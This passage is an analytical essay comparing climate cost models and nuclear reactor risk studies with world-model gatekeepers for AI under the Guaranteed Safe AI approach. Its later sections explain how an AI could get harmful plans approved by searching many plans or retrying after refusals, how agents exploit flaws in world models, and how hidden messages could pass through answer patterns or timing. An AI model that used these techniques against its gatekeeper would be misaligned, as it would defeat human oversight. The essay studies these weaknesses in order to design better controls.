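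The administration has not applied the same standard to other uncertain forecasts. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026), the agency's analysis estimated savings of $1.3 trillion through 2055 and costs of almost $1.5 trillion, mainly for extra fuel and repairs. The net loss was about $180 billion. Assuming cheaper fuel changed this to a net gain of about $250 billion, ignoring fuel costs after two and a half years changed it to a gain of almost $800 billion, and doing both changed it to a gain of $920 billion.

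None of these totals includes climate damage or harm from dirtier air. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) gives EPA's estimate that the repeal will add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. Multiplying that by an SCC gives a rough estimate of the missing climate cost. At $8 a tonne, the cost is about $66 billion, and three of the four scenarios still show a gain. At $51, it is about $420 billion, and two scenarios show a gain. At $190, it is about $1.6 trillion, and no scenario shows a gain. The choice of SCC would therefore have mattered a great deal if costs and benefits had determined the decision.

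However, EPA did not base the repeal on its cost-benefit analysis. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over emissions that harm people through global warming. It also used climate models to argue that ending all emissions from American vehicles would change temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. For this second argument, EPA calculated the physical effects but did not convert them into harm, even though a change too small to measure can be expensive when it affects the whole world for centuries.

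On 14 September 2026, EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of the 2024 carbon rules for power plants, with projected savings of $310 billion, and proposed to repeal the rest. Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that the earlier proposal for this repeal put no price on climate damage. The environmental group NRDC has sued, and its staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) accuse EPA of hiding the repeal's full cost in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*. The SCC survives in some states. Pope (2026) notes in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to it.

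### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, nuclear regulators also had to judge the risk of accidents that no commercial reactor had yet suffered. The Atomic Energy Commission hired a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate that risk. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

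The team used event trees, which start with a mishap and branch according to whether each safety system works. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every ten years. Two diesel generators can then run the cooling pumps, and if both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can take over. With invented probabilities of 0.09% that both generators fail and 5% that the steam pump fails, the tree looks like this:

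| Generators | Steam pump | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Core stays cool | Once in 10 years |
| Both fail | Works | Core stays cool | Once in 12,000 years |
| Both fail | Fails | Core melts | Once in 220,000 years |

The 0.09% comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. Each generator might fail to start (2%) or be out for maintenance (1%), so it is unavailable about 3% of the time. If the two generators fail independently, the chance of losing both is 3% of 3%, or 0.09%.

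The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. Suppose one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or contaminated fuel. The chance of losing both rises to about 0.37%, and the core melts once in 54,000 years. A third generator exposed to the same causes would lower the risk by only about a fifth. Even if all the probabilities are somewhat wrong, the tree helps an engineer see that moving one generator to higher ground may reduce the risk more than buying another.

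Rasmussen's team combined many such trees and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It then modelled the release of radiation, the weather, evacuation and the resulting deaths. The executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers and concluded that the reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill a thousand people. The comparison counted only early deaths, leaving out later cancers.

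### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study at once, and pressure from Congress led the NRC to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Failure data were limited, the statistics were sometimes poor, and the study had no reliable way to account for failures that shared a cause. The group also found that the study's summary described it poorly and could be misused in arguments about reactor safety.

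The group still judged the trees sound and urged the NRC to use them more widely, for example to direct inspectors to the equipment that mattered most. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Safety rules at the time focused on the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents. The accident therefore strengthened the case for using the team's fault and event trees, soon after the NRC had rejected its overall risk estimate.

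### An estimate as one input

The NRC brought the method back gradually. In 1986 it adopted safety goals, and it later used a core-damage rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. From 1988 it asked the operator of every plant to look for the plant's weaknesses. In a 1995 policy it called for wider use of risk estimates alongside traditional engineering rules, and in 1998 it issued guidance on how operators could use the estimates to justify changes to a plant. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed", to distinguish it from decisions based on the estimates alone.

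Suppose the operator of the example plant wants more time for generator maintenance, which would raise each generator's chance of being unavailable from 3% to 4%. Under the 1998 guidance, the NRC treats an added core-damage risk below one in a million per year as very small. If the added risk is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the NRC will consider the change when the plant's total risk is below about one in 10,000. It would normally refuse a change that adds more risk than that range allows.

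If the generators fail independently, the extra maintenance adds 3.5 in a million to the plant's risk. Including shared causes of failure quadruples the estimate of the plant's original risk from losing grid power, but the maintenance still adds about 3.2 in a million. A serious error in the total risk can therefore leave the decision unchanged.

Even if the estimated risk is very small, the operator must also show that the plant will meet existing rules, keep enough safety margin and still have several layers of protection, and must monitor the results. An operator can't justify removing the containment building, which holds in radiation after a meltdown, by calculating that a meltdown will never happen. Regulators require these layers partly because the calculation may have missed something.

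### Predicted and observed accidents

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's rate would imply about one core melt. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, which destroyed five reactor cores. If the predicted rate were right, the chance of three or more independent accidents would be about 8%. The summary of WASH-1400 gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. If that range applied to core melts, the rate could be as high as one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is about the rate at which cores have been destroyed.

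This is a better result than the study's reputation suggests, but the comparison is rough. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the study didn't cover, and counting partial melts in smaller early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the observed rate. The United States alone had one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate, but even at the predicted rate there was about a 22% chance of at least one melt over that period.

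Near misses provide more data. In 1982 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used incidents at American plants from 1969 to 1979, including Three Mile Island, to estimate the rate of severe core damage. Their estimate was between about one in 600 and one in 200 per reactor-year, more than thirty times Rasmussen's figure. The industry argued for a much lower rate, and plants made many changes after Three Mile Island, so the estimate is a poor guide to reactors today. But it suggests that Rasmussen's study underestimated the risk at the plants of its own time.

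The Fukushima accident confirmed the warning about shared causes. A tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment at once, and the cores of three reactors melted. These reactors belonged to the same broad family as those at Peach Bottom. Event and fault trees could represent such a flood only if analysts had included one that large.

### Why the trees lasted

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped the model's overall risk figure but kept its fault and event trees, which help engineers find weak points even when the total is unreliable. Agencies used the social cost of carbon mainly to convert tonnes of emissions into dollars, so when the government rejected the number, they had little else from the models to keep.

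Better data explain part of the difference. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and near misses let them test parts of an accident sequence without waiting for a meltdown. Climate modellers can't observe a near miss for 5 °C of warming. But good data can't be the whole reason the NRC kept the method, because Lewis's group recommended it while criticising the data.

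A power plant is also a bounded system with a list of equipment, although Fukushima showed that the boundary can fail. After 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission narrowed its analysis further. Its everyday decisions rely mostly on the chance of core damage or a large early release of radiation, and rarely on a full forecast of deaths and economic loss. A social cost of carbon estimate can't stop at an intermediate outcome like core damage, because its purpose is to put a price on the final harm.

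The agreed thresholds came too late to explain why the method survived the 1970s, but they help explain why it lasted. An operator whose estimate is ten times below a limit can still meet the limit despite a large error. In a cost-benefit analysis, any error in the social cost of carbon changes the total, and it can reverse the result when the other costs and benefits are nearly equal.

The SCC's legal footing is the explanation that best fits the timing of its changes. Presidents disbanded the working group in March 2017, restored it on 20 January 2021 and disbanded it again on 20 January 2025. The last two dates were inauguration days, and no new evidence appeared on either. As with the SCC, no statute required risk models for existing nuclear plants in the 1970s, but the NRC was an independent commission and later wrote them into some of its rules, including those for new reactor designs.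 The 2007 ruling gave the SCC some protection, but it concerned a fuel economy law and did not commit the government to any particular estimate.

The two cases differ more in who gained from an accurate answer than in political conflict, since nuclear power was also bitterly controversial when the NRC kept the trees. A nuclear plant's owner gains from accuracy because a meltdown would ruin it, and because a good risk model can show which costly requirements add little safety. In the early 1980s, the owners of the Zion and Indian Point plants paid for their own full risk studies to answer critics who wanted the plants closed. A company that emits carbon bears almost none of the resulting harm, so it gains from a low SCC whether or not the figure is accurate.

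## Which weaknesses of climate models carry over to an AI gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper needs less from its model than a climate economist does. DICE computes the best path for emissions over centuries, and almost any error in its damage function changes that path. A gatekeeper only has to decide whether one proposed action stays within a limit. If the limit on the chance of a blackout is one in a thousand and the model's estimate is one in 50,000, the estimate could be almost fifty times too low and the decision would still be right.

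Many AI actions are also small, and their results appear quickly. Suppose an AI system sets hourly bids for one large battery in the power market. It makes 8,760 decisions a year, and engineers see each result within the hour. A year without a serious failure would rule out a failure rate above about one in 2,900 decisions, with 95% confidence. A bad bid loses some money, and the operator can correct it an hour later. The operator could also renew the approval every week.

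Climate modellers have never had feedback like this, but the advantages are greatest where a whole-world model is least necessary. A gatekeeper hardly needs one to judge a battery's bids, but it does need one to judge the power-market rule, which is a large change, slow to show its effects and hard to undo.

### Harm, time and catastrophe

The definition of harm has the same role in a gatekeeper as the damage function has in a climate model. If the definition is narrow, the problem is milder than in climate economics. For example, a specification about blackouts can be based on the number of homes without power, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to the outages, much as nuclear regulators mostly stop their analysis at core damage. A broad definition makes the problem worse than in climate economics. The damage function in DICE has temperature as its only input, so economists can at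 least argue about the shape of a single curve, whereas AI systems can do harm through fraud, accidents or bad medical advice, which have no common input.

Narrow definitions have their own weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The example specification limits blackouts that hit more than a million homes, so a plan that cuts off 900,000 homes every winter would pass. An AI looking for the cheapest plan within the limit might well find that one. Developers could try to learn a fuller definition from people's choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data would fit several definitions equally well.

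A limit on probability needs no discount rate, so it avoids one of the most disputed choices in climate economics, but the choice of time horizon partly takes its place. A five-year horizon counts a blackout in year five fully and ignores one in year six, while a 5% discount rate would still give harm in year six about 75% of its weight. Suppose the new rule creates a 0.015% chance of a major blackout in each of the first five years, and a 0.1% chance in each later year, after some plants have closed. The rule passes with a five-year horizon, because the total chance is 0.075%, but fails with a ten-year horizon, because the total is almost 0.6%.

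The time horizon and the accepted level of risk are value judgements, like the weight given to future people. But the problem is milder for an AI gatekeeper, because most readers can understand "one in a thousand within five years" and a public body can set both numbers before a developer submits anything.

The closest counterpart to extreme warming is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Weitzman's infinite expected loss does not arise, because the gatekeeper compares a probability with a limit and never multiplies it by the size of the harm. But the evidence is much worse, because climate scientists could narrow their estimates of warming by combining independent evidence, and no comparable evidence exists for loss of control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the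 chance of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. It also accepts that the true likelihood is very hard to establish, and argues for precaution on that ground.

The paper's guardrail would become stricter when its risk estimate was uncertain. Under a 1% limit, it could block an action with an estimated risk of 0.5% if the plausible range was 0.1% to 2%. This is sensible, but the range covers only the neural network's errors in working out what its theories imply. A hazard missing from all the theories would not widen it. Monitoring would also help less, since an AI that has escaped control might interfere with the monitor. The tail problem is therefore worse than in climate policy for actions that could lead to loss of control, though it almost disappears for the battery, where the largest possible loss is known.

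### A developer that models its own product

The freedom to choose a model's inputs is a worse problem for AI approval than for climate policy. Climate modellers can choose inputs that favour their preferred policy, but few of them make money from the answer, and rival teams publish their own models. An AI developer seeking approval would make money from a low estimate of harm and would know more about its system than the regulator. Liability for accidents would reduce the temptation to underestimate harm, as the fear of a ruinous meltdown does for the owner of a nuclear plant, but only for harm that courts can trace to the developer and that it can afford to pay for.

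Dalrymple and colleagues think their design would help. In other safety-critical industries, they note, developers have to state every assumption behind a risk estimate, and the regulator can challenge any of them. An explicit world model would allow the same for AI, but the regulator would see only the version that the developer submits. Suppose the developer builds 20 equally defensible versions, whose errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, and submits the one that gives the lowest harm. On average that estimate will be too low by about 1.9 standard errors, even though none of the 20 versions is biased. (A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error.)

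### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for anyone who ranks options by estimated value. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will be disappointed by that amount on average, even though each estimate taken alone is right on average.

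An AI that proposes plans to a gatekeeper can create the same effect on a much larger scale. Suppose the gatekeeper rejects any plan it estimates will do more than $6 billion of harm, and its estimates have a standard error of $2 billion. If every plan the AI considers would really do $10 billion of harm, the gatekeeper should reject them all.

| Plans searched | Harm of the safest-looking plan understated by | Its estimated harm | Chance that at least one plan passes |
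|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | $10.0 billion | 2% |
| 3 | 0.85 | $8.3 billion | 7% |
| 30 | 2.0 | $5.9 billion | 50% |
| 100 | 2.5 | $5.0 billion | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | $3.5 billion | over 99.9% |

Even a test that wrongly passes only one plan in fifty stops almost nothing if the AI can search a thousand plans and submit the best-looking one. The AI can get bad plans approved without intending to deceive, simply by keeping the plans that score well. It can do this without access to the gatekeeper's model if it is allowed to revise a plan after each refusal and try again.

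The curse weakens, though slowly, when some plans really are safer than others, because the safest-looking plan is then more likely to be the safest. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that, with three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported. It falls to 0.07 when the options lie three standard errors apart.

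A mistake that affects every plan equally doesn't change which one looks safest, so searching through more plans doesn't make it worse. Rare, large mistakes are more dangerous than the table suggests. If the model wrongly treats one plan in 10,000 as harmless, a person who picks a plan at random will almost never pick one of those, but an AI that searches 100,000 plans will come across about ten such plans.

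To correct this bias, Smith and Winkler use Bayesian statistics to move each estimate towards the average for similar plans. Suppose such plans do $10 billion of harm on average, and their true harm and the errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of $2 billion. The gatekeeper should then halve the gap between each estimate and the average, so an estimate of $5 billion becomes $7.5 billion and the plan fails. If the assumed spread and error are right, this removes the bias no matter how many plans the AI has searched. But nobody can measure how large the error is in a ten-year forecast of a new market rule's effects.

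The optimizer's curse has had little effect on climate models. The solver in DICE searches for the best path, but it can change only emission cuts and saving, so few errors in the model can distort the result. It is the clearest case of a weakness that is minor in climate economics but serious in AI approval.

### Agents that exploit a model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, offers direct evidence that an agent can learn to exploit a model's mistakes. Developers often train the agent inside a learned model of the world because real trials are slow or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of agents that pass through the walls of a simulated maze. It also mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person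 along. This case shows the harm a system can cause when it acts on a wrong model outside a simulation, although the robotaxi wasn't searching for a loophole.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is hard to avoid. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one strategy above another that would do better in the real world. Except in trivial cases, a model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly must rank at least one pair of strategies backwards, provided the agent can adjust its strategy gradually. Considering only near-optimal strategies doesn't prevent this.

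The theorem alone is less alarming than it sounds, because the reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible:

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

H is the planning horizon in steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, and δ is the model's worst error, across all situations, in the probabilities of what happens next. If ε is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst error of 1% then allows 11 steps and one of 0.01% allows 101, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a worst error a hundred times smaller. Because δ is the worst error, a single situation that the model gets completely wrong cuts the guaranteed horizon to two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

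This supports short approvals, and so does a small experiment in *Dream-MPC* (2026), in which an agent had to swing a simulated jointed pendulum upright. The reward predicted by the learned model stayed close to the reward the agent actually earned, which suggests little exploitation of the model. According to the paper, this is probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. A single pendulum experiment is weak evidence, but the result fits the theory. An operator could manage the battery's bids in the same way, but not the closure of a power station.

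The usual defence, called pessimism, is to penalise the agent for entering situations where the model is uncertain. A pessimistic gatekeeper would block unfamiliar plans, including many good ones. Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to improve the model instead. They show a judge two imagined sequences of events and ask which is more realistic, concentrating on situations where the model is least certain. In one set of mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of steps that the model predicted correctly from 88% to 97%. The judge in their tests was a program that knew the right answer. People could probably judge mazes too, since they know that walls are solid, but few could tell which of two imagined bidding wars was more realistic. Their method is therefore more promising for the physical half of a whole-world model than for the social half.

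Unlike the operators of these agents' models, a gatekeeper's operator can keep the model secret and limit the number of attempts, which leaves the AI less to learn from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a guardrail should reject requests that rest on a nearly impossible condition, because its estimates are least reliable there and a capable AI could use them as a loophole.

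### When people react to the rule or the forecast

The American economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem for economic policy in 1976. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a pattern in past data may disappear when the policy changes. Marcellino and Salmon quote his conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". The standard example is the Phillips curve, a past link between high inflation and low unemployment. It seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but the link broke down once workers and firms came to expect the inflation and allowed for it in wages and prices.

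Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, sets out the argument in two equations:

next Y = F(Y, X, θ, shocks)

X = G(Y, λ, shocks)

Y is the state of the economy and X is what the policymaker does, such as setting an interest rate. λ describes the policymaker's rule, and θ describes how people behave. Lucas argued that θ depends on λ, so a modeller who estimates θ from past data can't assume it will stay the same when λ changes.

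Suppose that past cuts of 10% in payments for spare capacity led owners to close only 1% of their plants, because they expected the government to reverse the cuts. If the new rule makes a 10% cut permanent, they might close 5%. The 1% estimate was correct for the old policy but wrong for the new one, and more data from those years would only make the modeller more confident in it.

How much this matters in practice is less certain. Rudebusch generated artificial data from a model in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its rule about as much as the US Federal Reserve had done. He fitted an ordinary model without explicit expectations to the data and found that its parameters stayed remarkably stable. An earlier study by Lindé, using a different model of the economy, had found significant shifts. Rudebusch has a good argument that his set-up is closer to the way central banks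 work, so the Lucas critique doesn't make every forecast of a policy change worthless. But his result concerns moderate changes to a familiar kind of rule, and an AI might propose a kind of market that no trader has seen.

People can also react to the forecast itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. In 1954 other economists showed that this is not always true. Suppose the chance of a power shortage is 9% if nobody expects one, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads generators to prepare, which lowers the real chance by half a point. A forecast of 6% is then correct, because it lowers the real chance to 6%. Such a forecast exists as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

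*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid infections is above 50%. Infections are low with distancing and high without it, so the outcome changes abruptly at that threshold. A high forecast therefore proves wrong, and so does a low one. Two separate forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can both be right. A gatekeeper already makes such a pair, since it predicts what will happen if it approves the action and what will happen if it doesn't. This accounts for its own reaction to the forecast, but not for other people's. For example, traders who hear that a rule has passed a safety check might keep less in reserve.

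A forecast can also make itself true. If a warning of shortages would cause hoarding and a reassuring forecast would prevent it, either forecast would prove accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that stay accurate even as they influence events, but that such predictions aren't always desirable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an AI predictor might in effect choose which forecast comes true. It suggests asking the predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, then using a second copy to check whether revealing that answer would do harm. This limits the predictor's influence, but the first forecast leaves out people's reactions to it, which still affect what happens after the approval.

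Reactions are a worse problem for AI approval than for climate models. People respond to climate policy too, but the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't depend on what anyone has forecast. Climate economists also have more than a century of temperature records and decades of economic output data for most countries. Records of what capable AI agents do in real markets cover a few years at most, and developers keep replacing the agents. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. If other traders in the power market also rely on AI, a model fitted to last year's bids may describe systems that are no longer running when the new rule takes effect.

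## Does a cautious upper bound on harm avoid these weaknesses?

Supporters of GS AI, including Ammann in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), argue that a model doesn't have to be right about everything as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it includes every possible outcome. For example, a forecast that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature, and that may be enough for a safety limit.

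A cautious upper bound would avoid some of the trouble in climate economics, because it needs only a ceiling on the damage from warming rather than the full curve that DICE uses. A sound bound would also avoid the optimiser's curse, since no plan's true risk could exceed its bound, however many plans were searched. But the ceiling has to be at least as high as every value that might be true. Economists can't rule out a loss of half the world's output at 6 °C of warming, so a sound bound on the damage would have to allow for at least that much. A gatekeeper using such a high bound would refuse many harmless actions.

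### Three steps to a blackout

Suppose the power-market rule can cause a major blackout only if three things happen in order. A large generating company must find a way to profit by holding back capacity, its rivals must copy it, and the grid operator must fail to respond before a cold evening. Nobody knows the exact probabilities, but experts agree that each step has at most a 10% chance once the earlier steps have happened. The risk of a blackout is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

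If the limit is one in ten thousand, the gatekeeper refuses the rule, even though the true risk might be tiny. If each step's true chance is about one in 215, the risk is one in ten million, a thousandth of the limit. The table shows how the decision changes with what the experts know.

| What the experts can defend | Upper bound on the risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is at most 10% likely, given the earlier steps | 1 in 1,000 | Refuse |
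| Each step is at most 4% likely, given the earlier steps | About 1 in 16,000 | Approve |
| Each step is at most 10% likely overall, with the links between steps unknown | 1 in 10 | Refuse |
| There are twenty routes to a blackout, each at most 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | Refuse |

In the third row, the experts know how likely each step is overall, but not how the steps depend on one another. A fuel shortage might cause all three, in which case the chance of all three is as high as the chance of one. Backup generators at a nuclear plant can also fail together from a shared cause, but assuming independence is even harder to justify in a market, where traders watch the same prices and each other.

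Ignoring links between effects can make a bound useless even when the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the rule moves somewhere between nothing and $1 billion from generators to households. The combined effect on the two groups is zero, but a model that bounds each effect separately would give a range from a $1 billion loss to a $1 billion gain. Better software can track such links, but only if the modeller knows about them.

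The modeller also has some choice over how many steps to divide the scenario into. Adding a fourth step with the same 10% ceiling would lower the bound to one in ten thousand. That ceiling is too low if the fourth step is almost certain once the others have happened, but a reviewer would have to understand the market to notice. None of these bounds holds if a blackout could happen in a way the experts didn't list.

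Some wrongful refusals are unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that an automatic guardrail must block some safe programs if it blocks every program whose behavior when run is dangerous. Otherwise, it could settle questions about arbitrary programs that no computer can settle. The theorem doesn't establish how many safe programs must be blocked, and a gatekeeper can avoid the problem by accepting only programs written in a restricted form that is easy to check. Soundness alone is still a low standard, since a gatekeeper that refuses everything never lets a dangerous program through.

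### Allowing for errors in the model

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an unreliable model with their (1 − ε)ⁿ rule. With an error chance ε of 0.001 per step, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A wrong prediction often does no harm, so the plan's actual chance of ending badly after 1,000 steps can be lower than 63%.

The rule assumes that the chance of an error stays at or below ε regardless of how the earlier steps turned out. If the modeller knows only the overall error rate for each step, and the errors could be linked in any way, the guaranteed minimum chance of no errors is 1 − nε. With ε = 0.1%, that is 90% after 100 steps and zero after 1,000.

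A small limit on risk requires an extremely reliable model. With ε at 0.001, the possible error in a single step is ten times the limit of one in ten thousand. An AI that acts every hour takes 8,760 steps in a year, so ε would have to be about one in 88 million to keep the total chance of a model error that year below one in ten thousand. Confirming that ε by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 years of hourly predictions without an error.

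Instead of guessing ε, researchers might measure a model's error as they build it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that learned world models can already come with a measurable error, and proposes agents that keep refining and checking their models as they act. This is promising, but data from the old market can't show how large the error will be under a new rule. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that accurate predictions don't by themselves make a system safe, because faults in what the system observes, remembers or does can also lead to harm.

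### Short approvals and backup controllers

Shorter approvals help with long horizons because they give people a chance to correct the model or stop the system between approvals. Without such intervention, ten consecutive approvals of 100 steps give the same 37% as one approval of 1,000 steps.

A backup can shorten the necessary forecast much further. Ammann's reply describes a design called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple, conservative one. The gatekeeper only has to show that the simple controller could still rescue the system after the next two steps or so, rather than prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

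Suppose an AI manages a large battery whose cells must never exceed 60 °C. The simple controller stops all charging and turns on the fans, after which the cells can warm by at most another 3 °C, so it must take over at 57 °C or below. Each step under the AI's control adds at most 2 °C. At 52 °C, two more steps would bring the cells to 56 °C at most, so the AI stays in charge. At 54 °C, two more steps could bring them to 58 °C, so the simple controller takes over after one. The cells are then at 56 °C or less and will peak at 59 °C or less. Engineers can measure both amounts of warming on a test bench, and they don't need to understand why the AI charges the battery when it does.

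This part of the case for GS AI is convincing. The design works because heat builds up gradually, a sensor can detect it, and stopping the charge limits it. None of these conditions holds if an AI copies itself to outside computers or publishes instructions for making a pathogen. The simple controller can't recall the copies by cutting the connection. To prevent such harm, the gatekeeper has to identify in advance which actions might lead to it, which requires the kind of forecast that the backup was supposed to make unnecessary.

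Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool and declined an offer to co-author the GS AI paper, likes the idea of monitoring. But in a comment on Ammann's reply, he wrote that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". His complaint about the name is fair, because the guarantee holds only while the model is valid, and an operator needs the monitor to find out when the guarantee has lapsed.

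### Dickson on missing rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann's reply quotes at length, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified software on the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof covered only the code, not the landing or even a short circuit in the computer.

Dickson sees two obstacles to going further. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and even with such rules, a model would need detailed data about the starting state of whatever it simulates. He thinks that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would take a simulation of a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A modeller studying misinformation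 from a chatbot wouldn't know whose minds to simulate.

Ammann answers that a bound needs far less detail. To show that a virus can't infect people, a model could check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it would let the virus in. Each check covers a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

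This reply deals well with the problem of starting data, because the test needs no information about any particular patient. It is weaker on missing rules. The test is sound only if biologists know every way into a cell. Checking one protein at a time might also miss some viruses, such as herpes simplex, that use several of their own proteins together to enter. DNA can also do harm without infecting anyone, for instance by encoding a toxin. So the modeller still has to know that the list of dangers is complete.

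Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time, because most of the difficulty is in modelling and specification, not in finding proofs. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and suggest counterexamples for human experts to review. AI has improved a great deal since that exchange and can certainly speed up the drafting, but drafting models faster doesn't provide observations that nobody has made.

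### Hatfield-Dodds on moving the problem

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says of the GS AI design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

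Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a proposal for DNA synthesis machines with safety proofs, made by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the GS AI paper. He thinks that proving a sequence safe for people would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that their proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else.

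That version is far more feasible, but it also supports Hatfield-Dodds's point, because all the difficult biology is now in the board's list, which the proof doesn't cover. The GS AI paper also includes the harder version, in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious bound. Ammann's 2026 plan acknowledges that as verification scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

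Moving a problem can still be useful, because threat modelling also relies on beliefs about cause and effect, and Dalrymple and colleagues are right that a world model makes such beliefs explicit. They also argue that if no model is accurate enough to verify a specification, presumably nobody can ensure that the system meets it at all. Even if that is true, it is a reason to keep the system switched off and does not make an inadequate model more reliable.

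### Can anyone put a bound on human psychology?

Ammann replied that GS AI is partly meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. So another commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

The reply gives part of an answer in its discussion of hidden messages. The gatekeeper could demand a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so it could send at most one bit of information per task. A third commenter suggested assuming that people are safe as long as they receive fewer than some number of bits.

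But the bits accumulate, so over 20 tasks an AI could choose among about a million patterns of answering and declining. The commenter who suggested the limit admitted that nobody knows a safe number, and that an AI might send extra information through the timing of its answers. Few practical tasks have only one correct solution anyway. For example, there are many acceptable ways to pay generators for spare capacity. Ammann would allow a looser cap on the information in the AI's choice, but someone would still have to decide how much is safe.

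Ammann recommends GS AI for fields with solid science and without chaotic behaviour, but concedes that it is less suited to problems that depend on individual people whose actions don't average out, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots. Electricity grids are on the list of good uses, and the ordinary evening demand of a million households does mostly average out, but the bids of five large generating companies don't. By Ammann's standard, then, a cautious bound is reasonable for running the grid but not for approving the power-market rule.

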